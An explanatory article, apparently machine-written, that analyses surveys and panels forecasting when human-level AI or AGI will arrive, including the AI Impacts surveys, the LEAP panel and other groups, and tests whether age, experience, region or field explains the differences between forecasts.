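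The pooled date of 2073 is harder to defend. It is late for an answer to the HLMI question and early for an answer to the FAOL question, so it represents few respondents to either. Adamczewski replies that science often combines things that are partly alike, and that the survey team already averages over people who named years and people who named probabilities. But those two forms are logically equivalent, while HLMI and FAOL are equivalent only if respondents read both as the survey team intended. If half of the FAOL group was forecasting adoption, the pooled curve mixes forecasts of two different events, and 2073 is not a forecast of either. He grants that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable". Someone who needs a single number can use 2073 as a compromise, but the separate dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, are more informative.

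### The shift between 2022 and 2023

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, but in the next fourteen months it moved 13 years earlier, and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. These later changes are too large to attribute to chance. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 surveys using Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages. Among people who named years for HLMI, the typical wait fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). The wait for FAOL fell by about 38 years (13 to 62).

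The broader group surveyed in 2023 doesn't explain the shift either. Authors from the two original conferences and authors from the four new venues gave HLMI dates only about three months apart. Their FAOL dates differed by about six years, which is still small compared with the 48-year shift. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions between the waves. It hasn't measured the effect, but there is no obvious reason why the new order would make both dates earlier.

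Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's first Claude models followed within months. Thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. The survey team mentions these events but doesn't claim to have shown that they caused the change in forecasts.

The narrower forecasts give this explanation some support. If language models had changed people's minds, forecasts about writing and research should have changed more than forecasts about driving or handling objects. Among respondents who named years, the wait for automating AI researchers fell by about 22 years, while the wait for automating truck drivers stayed the same. The wait fell by six years for a machine that writes a bestseller and by five for one that gives good answers to unsettled factual questions, but hardly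 changed for folding laundry and assembling Lego. One exception is a robot that outruns the best human runners, for which the wait fell by three and a half years. Waits that were already short also had less room to fall.

That last point may explain another oddity. Forecasts for the 32 tasks in both waves moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected in less than ten years. The comparison with 2016 is stranger, because the HLMI forecast moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, while forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare over the same period moved later.

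AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024. Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, posted on 31 October 2025, that the results were "coming soon". In early 2026 RAND's review still treated the 2023 wave as the most recent large survey, and 2047 and 2116 appear to remain the series' most recently published forecasts. The respondents answered in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

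### The critics and the replies

Most public criticism of the series has been about its questions on risk. Half of the 2023 respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more, and that figure made headlines in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then reported objections from researchers who thought the survey leaned towards alarm. Some of these objections also apply to the survey's estimates of when human-level AI will arrive.

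Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. The questions about HLMI's effects do make that assumption, but the timing questions don't, since people could answer "never" or give a probability of zero. Still, if others who doubt HLMI declined for the same reason, the timing estimates don't include their views.

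In 2023, 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. If all of them believed HLMI would never come, the other 85% would have to give it an average probability of 59% for the average of the whole group to reach 50%. On a smooth curve through the published points, that happens in about 2057 instead of 2047. This is an upper limit on their effect, and it is surely too pessimistic. According to AI Impacts, these people could see only the first three pages, and extinction comes up only on the third.

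The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey are a bigger source of uncertainty. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most of them could not have objected to the questions, though the emails linked to earlier waves. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could say why they were declining. Only 12 used it, and two of them gave reasons related to the consequences they expected from such research. Grace also defends the 15% response rate. A survey of AI researchers published in 2025, which was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI and recruited in a similar way, got 4%.

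Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that it attracted junior people, who get less email, and the lower response rate among highly cited authors suggests she was right. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers at those conferences study the effects of AI on society and might well be more sceptical about HLMI, but they are few compared with the authors at the six venues, so including them could change the combined date only a little.

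Other critics pointed to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy. It has connections to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main concerns. Grace told Scientific American that opinions at AI Impacts are more varied than people think. She later added that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that the team paid respondents about $100,000 in total to reduce bias. In 2022 she had also tried invitations with various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The response rates were all 8% or 9% before reminders, though she was also adjusting other parts of the invitation. The survey's abstract includes the date 2116, which a team trying to make AI look imminent would be unlikely to put there.

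Dietterich's broadest complaint was that he doubted most respondents had analysed the questions carefully, and nobody asked them to justify their predictions. He was talking about risk, but the same weakness affects predictions of when humans will no longer have an advantage at any work, if people who have rarely thought about it answer in a minute or two. Grace largely agrees. She lists the inconsistency of experts' answers under different wordings first among the survey's limitations, and says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. She defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to act on some guess about the future of AI, and that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

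## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of 2025–26

For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute has sent the same people five or six forecasting questions roughly every month since June 2025. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, which Dietterich criticized for not asking respondents to justify their predictions, LEAP asks them to explain each answer. It also gives prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. In spring 2026 it asked about AGI. The experts' typical median year was 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives this century, so 2050 is not the year by which they gave AGI an even chance.

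### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI, so it drew up lists in four fields, according to Murphy and colleagues. The computer science list covered the most-cited authors in different age groups and people who had written top-rated conference papers. The economics list covered leading economists, including those who study AI and new technology. The industry list covered people who had contributed to leading AI models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money, and the policy list covered research staff at institutions that work on AI. The institute also invited people from Time magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

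By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry experts and 68 economists. More than half were policy experts or economists, groups that surveys of conference authors rarely include. This mix may not affect the forecast dates much, since the four groups' forecasts rarely differed significantly in the first three waves.

For comparison, the institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the US population, but most of this group had been especially active in its earlier studies and may be more patient with long questions than the average American.

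Of the 4,013 people on the extended lists, only 280 (7%) completed a survey. The remaining panelists presumably joined on someone's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the original lists but 28% of respondents, while employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the lists but 8% of respondents. The institute corrects for this by weighting the answers, so that on average a company employee counts about twice and a person with ties to effective altruism less than half. The weights barely changed the results, but they would not reveal a bias if the company employees who joined think differently from those who didn't.

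The panelists put in much more effort than most survey respondents. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 16 minutes for the whole 2023 AI Impacts survey, and the superforecasters spent twice as long as the experts. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters half that.

Returning to the same people also lets the institute measure changes of mind directly. In its first wave, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. It repeated the question nine months later, in the same wave as the AGI question. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from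 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. New recruits can't have caused this rise, but dropouts could have affected it, because the comparison excludes them and the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

### The AGI question

The institute asked the panel the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work, on at least 90% of the tasks in each occupation. A system that fell short in a single occupation would not qualify, however well it did in the others. The comparison is with how professionals performed in 2025, so the target doesn't move if people later do better work with AI's help.

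A footnote in the institute's article gives a different definition, which requires AI to exceed "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is harder to meet in that top performers are better than 90th-percentile ones, but easier in that it omits the limit of five times the human cost and doesn't mention every occupation. Panelists probably used the main definition, since the article gives it when describing the question.

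The panelists forecast the arrival of AGI indirectly. They gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then said when they would expect this majority if it ever came about. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

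### Why 2050 is not the year of even odds

The dates are conditional. They describe only the futures in which the majority comes about before 2100, and the typical expert thought there was a 20% chance that it would not. To get the overall probability for any year *t*, one multiplies:

P(by *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by *t*, if before 2100)

| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
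|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

For the overall probability to be 50%, the conditional probability must be 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. If the superforecasters were as uncertain as the experts, their overall probability would reach 50% in about 2054.

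This calculation treats the medians of a group as if they were the answers of one person, and that can go wrong. Suppose a panel had only three members:

| | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Year of even odds overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 100% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Second panelist | 80% | 2040 | About 2047 |
| Third panelist | 60% | 2080 | About 2093 |
| Median | 80% | 2050 | 2050 |

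Multiplying the group's medians would again give about 2057, but the middle panelist's own year of even odds is 2050. With other answers, the estimate could be too early instead. There is no error if the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle on every answer. This pattern seems likely to hold roughly, so 2057 is probably a fair estimate, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

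LEAP's range from 2039 to 2065 runs from the median of the experts' 25% years to the median of their 75% years. It shows how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much the experts disagree, so it doesn't mean that half of them named a year in that period. For the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance in the experts' combined beliefs and disagreement for 51%. The standard deviation of the combined beliefs was therefore about 1.4 times what individual uncertainty alone would produce (1/√0.49). If the AGI answers follow the same pattern, the middle half of the panel's combined beliefs covers roughly 37 years instead of 26.

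LEAP's date of 2057 is surprisingly late, 14 years after the one in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, and its panelists answered two and a half years later, after a period of fast progress. Both differences should have made their date earlier.

This may be partly because LEAP's definition refers to occupations, as did the AI Impacts question that produced much later dates. Asking first whether AGI will arrive at all may also make people think of reasons it might not.

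### Forecasting a vote

A question about how panelists would vote had already caused the institute trouble. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's November 2025 report described this predicted share of votes as a probability, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that most closely matched the rapid scenario.

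Bouchard spotted the mistake. The following month the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained that the institute had mixed up three questions, which can have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
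| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% |

For the second answer, she thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. That gives 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. For the third, she expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, which averages 35%. The average is her best answer because the institute penalised the square of the error. If it had penalised the size of the error instead, she should have answered 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

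Readers cannot infer from such an answer what the person believes about AI. One person might predict that half the panel will choose "rapid" because she gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects every panelist to judge it correctly. Another might predict the same because he expects the panelists to answer at random.

It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The survey asked for a percentage of panelists, but a footnote in the report described the result as the probability of the panel's choice, and the main text gave it as the probability of rapid progress. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what it asked. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it.

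The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", but its researchers defended asking about votes. In 2030 they can count the votes and score the forecasts, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that Bob's forecast of his colleagues' votes is still useful, and that the institute can reward him for accuracy. titotal replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel, and suggested asking about both. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest.

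The 2026 AGI question also asks about a vote, but it avoids the worst of these problems. Panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, so the 80% is a probability. However, it is not the probability that AGI will exist. Suppose someone gives AGI an 85% chance of existing before 2100, and thinks the panel would have a 90% chance of recognising it if it exists and a 20% chance of wrongly announcing it if it doesn't. They should answer about 80%. Someone who gives AGI only a 75% chance should give about the same answer if they are almost certain that the panel would recognise it and see a 25% chance of a false announcement. The institute's article describes the vote correctly, but under the heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100.

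The vote probably affects the date more than the probability. Most panelists might not accept that a system meets so strict a definition until years after it does. Most could also accept an impressive system too early, when it still falls short in a few occupations.

The argument about scoring is weaker here as well. The institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years, so panelists had to imagine who would be voting in 2050. Few of them can expect a prize for an accurate forecast. But nobody is likely to test an AI system in every non-physical occupation, and a vote at least gives the question a definite answer.

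### Forecasts from groups chosen differently

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for a scenario called AI 2027, expects much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that they all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. It is narrower than AGI, but they also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

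This second milestone requires more skill than LEAP's definition of AGI, under which AI need only beat the 90th-percentile professional. Yet LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. The difference in definitions can't explain the gap between the forecasts, and makes it more striking. The project's dates are earlier because they assume no deliberate slowdown, but probably not by decades.

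Events between May and November may explain part of the difference. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. At that time, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. LEAP's panelists answered months before METR's estimate and might give earlier dates now. Their short-range forecasts had already tended to be too cautious, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*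 acknowledged about one programming test.

Still, the project's agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among several hundred independent experts would be, because its members work together, share a model and reacted to the same report. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. METR's estimate was also rough, and its researchers would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. But critics can check each step of the project's calculations, which they cannot do with a panel's median. Several simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

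A survey of US national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also produced early dates. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, invited 350 people and got answers from 111, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. Asked when AI would reach the level of general intelligence, 63% of those who answered expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence about five years later.

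These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI-like systems, and the percentages are presumably based on the 50% years. If so, the typical respondent's 50% year was 2032 or earlier, about 25 years before the typical LEAP expert's.

| Group | Asked or published in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
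| LEAP experts | April–May | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; even odds by about 2057 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median of 2047 if so |
| National security specialists | April–July | "AGI-like" systems | 63% of respondents expect them by 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
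| AI Futures Project | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Timing explains little of the gap between LEAP and the national security survey, because LEAP's panelists were answering questions during the same weeks. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the security survey opened right after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared. Working in policy also doesn't seem to produce early dates by itself, since LEAP's policy experts made much the same forecasts as its computer scientists in the first three waves. The two surveys also share some designers, as the Forecasting Research Institute advised on the security survey and employs two of its four authors.

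Recruitment is a more likely cause. The security survey recruited through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people who see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented. Some 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The result also depends heavily on the 239 people who were invited but didn't complete the survey. If all of them expected AGI-like systems after 2032, the share expecting such systems by 2032 would fall from 63% to 20%, though that is an extreme assumption. LEAP had an even lower participation rate, but its researchers at least know how its members differ from the people on its lists.

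Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of the professional forecasting community. They cite the AI Futures Project's model and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which sounds like an easier milestone. LEAP's superforecasters, who had proved their accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave a median of 2047 that same spring, and even that date assumed AGI would arrive before 2100. However, they earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, not on forecasts of technology decades ahead.

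## Whether age or experience explains the differences

Wording and definitions account for much of the spread between surveys, but people who answer the same question still disagree by decades. In 2018 Ford suggested that age might be part of the reason, telling The Verge that there was probably a "rough correlation" between how young researchers were and how optimistic they were. Several of his interviewees were in their seventies and had been through the field's ups and downs, and he thought that working on AI for decades might make people somewhat more pessimistic.

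A reader commenting on *2025 in ai predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, had the same impression, writing that older people, usually researchers, seemed to expect progress later. Neither Ford nor this reader gave any figures. If they are right, the date a survey produces depends partly on how old its respondents are, so anyone comparing two surveys would have to allow for that.

### Two opposite predictions

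The Maes-Garreau law, by contrast, holds that people predict that exciting technologies will arrive in the last years of their own lives, just in time to benefit from them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, proposed it in 2007, influenced by the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes looked for people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year in which the person would turn 70, and the two matched for everyone. Nobody kept the data, and Kelly got the story from Brooks, who gave the latest date in Ford's book. Kelly then did a small search for predictions of a technological singularity, which supported only the much weaker claim that many people expect one within their lifetimes.

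The supposed motive is the hope of escaping death. AI Impacts points out that copying a mind into a computer might save a person fairly directly, whereas human-level AI would not obviously do so. The law could therefore hold for predictions about mind copying but not for predictions about human-level AI.

The two ideas are easy to tell apart in principle. Let *A* be a person's age and *W* the number of years she expects to wait for human-level AI. Ford's suggestion is that *W* rises with *A*. Under the Maes-Garreau law, someone who expects to live to age *L* gives

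*W* = *L* − *A*,

so that *W* falls by one year for each additional year of age. For people who expect to live to 80, the predictions for 2018 are:

| Age in 2018 | Ford's suggestion | Maes-Garreau law |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Earliest dates | 2068 |
| 50 | Later dates | 2048 |
| 70 | Latest dates | 2028 |

Age may also make no difference to people's forecasts. Even then, young people would be more likely than old people to name a date within their lifetimes, because they have longer to live. So if a poll finds that most young researchers expect to see human-level AI and most old ones don't, that is no evidence for either idea.

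### What Ford's interviews can show

Ford did not publish ages beside the anonymous guesses, so nobody else can calculate the correlation he suspected. The two men who let him print their names show the opposite pattern. Kurzweil, who was 70, said 2029, and Brooks, who was 63, said 2200. Kurzweil's guess fits the Maes-Garreau law very well, since he would be 81 in 2029, but Brooks's date is far beyond his own lifetime.

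Among the people who discussed dates without putting their names to a guess, the dates don't line up by age either. Marcus, in his late forties, thought 2050 was the most likely date. LeCun, about ten years older, spoke of 50 or 100 years. Hinton, who was 70, gave a range of 10 to 100 years, which covered both of the others' dates.

Even if every respondent's age were known, Ford's sample would be too small to reliably detect a modest correlation between age and forecast. With 18 answers, a correlation must exceed about 0.47 in either direction to reach the usual 5% significance level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20. If the true correlation among AI researchers were 0.3, which could fairly be called "rough", a sample of 18 would reach that threshold only about one time in five. So even if Ford is right about researchers in general, his interviews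 would probably fail to show it.

A comparison within the 2012–13 survey is a little more informative. The most-cited authors whom Müller and Bostrom polled were older than the average academic, yet their median year for a 50% chance was the same as the Greek association's, and their median for a 90% chance was 23 years earlier. If decades in the field made people pessimistic, the most-cited authors should have named later dates. But only 29 of them and 26 of the Greek group replied, and the groups differ in much besides age, so the comparison can't rule out that another difference offset an effect of age.

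### Public predictions since 1950

Researchers at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) searched the literature and found 257 public predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used this collection to test the Maes-Garreau law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. They subtracted that year from the predicted date, so zero meant AI would arrive in the year the predictor was expected to die. Only 12 of the 55 results (22%) were within five years of zero, and they concluded that the data did not support the law.

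Their paper gives no figure for how many such results chance would produce. As a rough estimate, if the results had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it, about one in six, or nine of the 55, would have fallen within five years of death. They found 12, and an excess of three is too small to support a law.

AI Impacts later edited the collection and tested the relation with age directly. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, which left 65. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that the correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait in this version was −0.017, practically zero.

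This counts against both ideas, since Ford's suggestion requires a positive correlation and the Maes-Garreau law a strongly negative one. But even if AI Impacts knew the age of everyone in the collection, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.23, so a weak correlation in either direction remains possible. The two effects could also cancel out if some veterans grow disillusioned while others hope AI will arrive in time to save them.

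A few very late dates can hide a modest relation among the other entries. For example, if someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, AI Impacts records the year 3000, although the person may expect it much sooner.

A more serious problem for Ford's suggestion is that people choose whether to make a public prediction. Researchers who have lived through several disappointments may prefer to say nothing, while people with exciting views have a reason to announce them. AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar groups and found that survey respondents predicted dates roughly a decade later. If the missing pessimists are mostly old, the collection hides the pattern Ford described. Surveys reduce this problem by inviting people whether or not they have anything to announce.

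### Years of experience in the conference surveys

The surveys of conference authors use different measures of experience, none of which is quite the same as age. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up how long ago each respondent had started a PhD. Their regression for the effect of question wording also estimates how the predicted wait for HLMI varied with this measure of seniority.

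A respondent one standard deviation more senior than another expected to wait about 10% longer for human-level AI. Ford found a difference in the same direction, but here the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% shorter to 42% longer, so the effect of seniority is unclear. For someone who would otherwise say 40 years, the estimate is 44 years, with an interval from 34 to 57. More-cited researchers expected slightly shorter waits, but this difference was also well within the margin of error.

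In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues used years since a respondent's first degree as a stand-in for age. Among 289 people, those who had earned their degrees earlier expected human-level AI slightly sooner, the opposite of what Ford would expect, but the estimated effect was only slightly larger than its standard error. Citations, working at a university and familiarity with AI safety did not predict respondents' dates either.

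In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups by time in their field and found no significant effect on the HLMI forecasts. Together the groups contained only 208 of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question. If the team had tested for a simple correlation in a sample of that size, any correlation above about 0.14 would have been significant. A similar comparison of 229 people by citation count also found no significant effect.

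| Predictions | Measure of age or experience | People | Link with the expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements, from 1950 | Age | Up to 65 | Correlation of −0.02 |
| 2016 survey | Years since starting a PhD | Up to 259 | 10% longer per standard deviation (15% shorter to 42% longer) |
| 2019 survey | Years since first degree | 289 | Slightly shorter, not significant |
| 2023 survey | Time in field | 208 | Not significant |

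Four analyses failed to find an effect of experience, and their estimates fall on both sides of zero. This is fairly good evidence that experience matters little among typical conference authors. It is weaker evidence about the people Ford had in mind, who have been through several decades of booms and disappointments. Few of the 2016 respondents can have done so, since half had worked in the field for six years or less.

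If one standard deviation of seniority in 2016 was eight years, a researcher with 32 more years of experience than another would be four standard deviations more senior. The central estimate implies that she would expect to wait about 1.5 times as long for human-level AI, but the confidence interval runs from half as long to four times as long. The survey could therefore have missed a large difference between new researchers and those with 40 years of experience.

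The 2019 results also raise doubt about Ford's reasoning, in which optimism is a general attitude that fades with experience. If some people are generally more optimistic about AI, those who expect human-level AI early should also expect early success on narrower tasks, such as writing a bestseller or winning a mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the two kinds of forecast, though the test is noisy because each person gave dates for only three narrower tasks.

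Nobody has yet tested this by asking a large group of researchers, including many over 60, for their ages. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel would be a good place to do so, since its organisers recruited highly cited computer scientists from several age groups.

### Region and field

The same regression showed little difference by seniority but a very large one by region. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

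After allowing for seniority, citations, gender and wording, the North American group still expected to wait 2.9 times as long as the Asian group (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.3), and the European group 1.7 times as long. The difference therefore can't be because one group started their research careers more recently.

Region here means where respondents first studied, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere. Their views seem to stem from something before their current job, though the survey can't show what. The gap between the North American and Asian forecasts also varied by task. The two groups expected almost the same wait for truck driving to be automated (10.6 years for North Americans and 10.2 for Asians), but the North Americans expected to wait twice as long for shop assistants' work (20.2 years against 10.0). The Europeans gave the earliest date of the three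 groups for the automation of AI research.

The 2016 survey's headline date for HLMI was 2061, but it would have been about 2046 if the survey had covered only researchers educated in Asia, and about 2090 if it had covered only those educated in North America. Grace and colleagues report that the Asian group also expected HLMI significantly sooner than the North American group in 2022 and 2023. The gap may have narrowed, since the Asian group expected HLMI only 11 years sooner than everyone else combined in 2023, but the 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America alone.

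The 2019 survey gives weaker support. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers educated in Asia predicted waits 49% shorter than those educated in North America, but they seem to have read a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The coefficient was −0.47, and because *e*^(−0.47) is 0.62, the waits were about 38% shorter. The same error affects their estimate for question wording. Respondents who named years rather than probabilities predicted waits about 43% shorter, not 57%.

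They also warn that neither result would remain statistically significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for studies that test many possible causes at once, because one or two are likely to look important by chance. The regional difference in 2019 is therefore uncertain by itself, but a gap in the same direction in four surveys is unlikely to be due to chance.

A person's field is also linked to the date. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the people in the MIRI collection by what they worked on. Among predictions made since 2000, the median dates were:

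| Group | People | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The gap between AGI researchers' predictions and those of other AI researchers was about five years among the most optimistic in each group and at least 60 years among the least optimistic. The groups are tiny, and part of the gap may come from the timing of the predictions, which were made over at least 12 years. But the gap agrees with the 2012–13 survey, and it could arise because optimists are more likely to enter AGI research, even if working in a field changes nobody's mind.

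Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people had arrived at their dates, for example from a model or from an expert's intuition, but the analysis used it to identify who was an expert. Kurzweil and Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The error does not affect their test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't use that column.

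### The same people three years later

Asking the same people again is a more direct way to find out what experience does than comparing older and younger people. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave answers about HLMI that the team could match with their earlier ones. As far as the team knew, nobody had done this before in a survey on AI progress.

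As a group, these 49 people had put the 50% year at 2062 when first asked. Three years later they put it at 2076. Their expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. Meanwhile the new sample of conference authors gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculate for the whole 2016 sample. (The original figure of 2061 came from a different way of averaging.)

| Group | 2016 | 2019 | Change | Definition in 2019 |
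|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 | 14 years later | Same as in 2016 |
| Separate samples of conference authors | 2058 | 2060 | 2 years later | Easier than in 2016 |

The two rows are not a fair comparison, so they support Ford less than they first appear to. The 49 people who had gained three years of experience became more pessimistic while the field as a whole did not, but the two groups were given different definitions of HLMI. The 49 got the 2016 definition again, which covers every task, while the new sample got the easier one, which covers only most tasks. The easier definition should have produced an earlier date, yet the date was two years later. With the old definition, the new sample might also have moved well past 2060.

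The shift among the 49 could also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change when they compared the group's two forecasts as a whole. When they separated the two versions of the question, people who gave probabilities for fixed years had moved significantly (*p* = 0.03), while people who named years had hardly moved (*p* = 0.86). If nothing had changed, at least one of two tests would give a *p*-value of 0.03 or lower about 6% of the time. A real loss of confidence should have appeared in both versions.

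The 49 were also not typical of the original respondents. Only 14% of those who replied in 2019 had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. This may be why the group's date was already a little later than the others' in 2016. It can't explain the shift between 2016 and 2019, since the same people answered both times, but the other 303 might not have shifted in the same way.

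Even if the shift was real, experience is an unlikely cause. The expected wait grew by 11 years in a little over three years. If ageing caused this growth and the rate stayed the same, a researcher's expected wait would grow by about 130 years over a 40-year career, and the most senior respondents would give waits more than a century longer than the newest ones. The surveys found no such gap. An event that affected everyone, such as a year of slow progress or failed promises, could change forecasts this quickly, but that would not be an effect of age.

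### Ageing, generation and the events of the time

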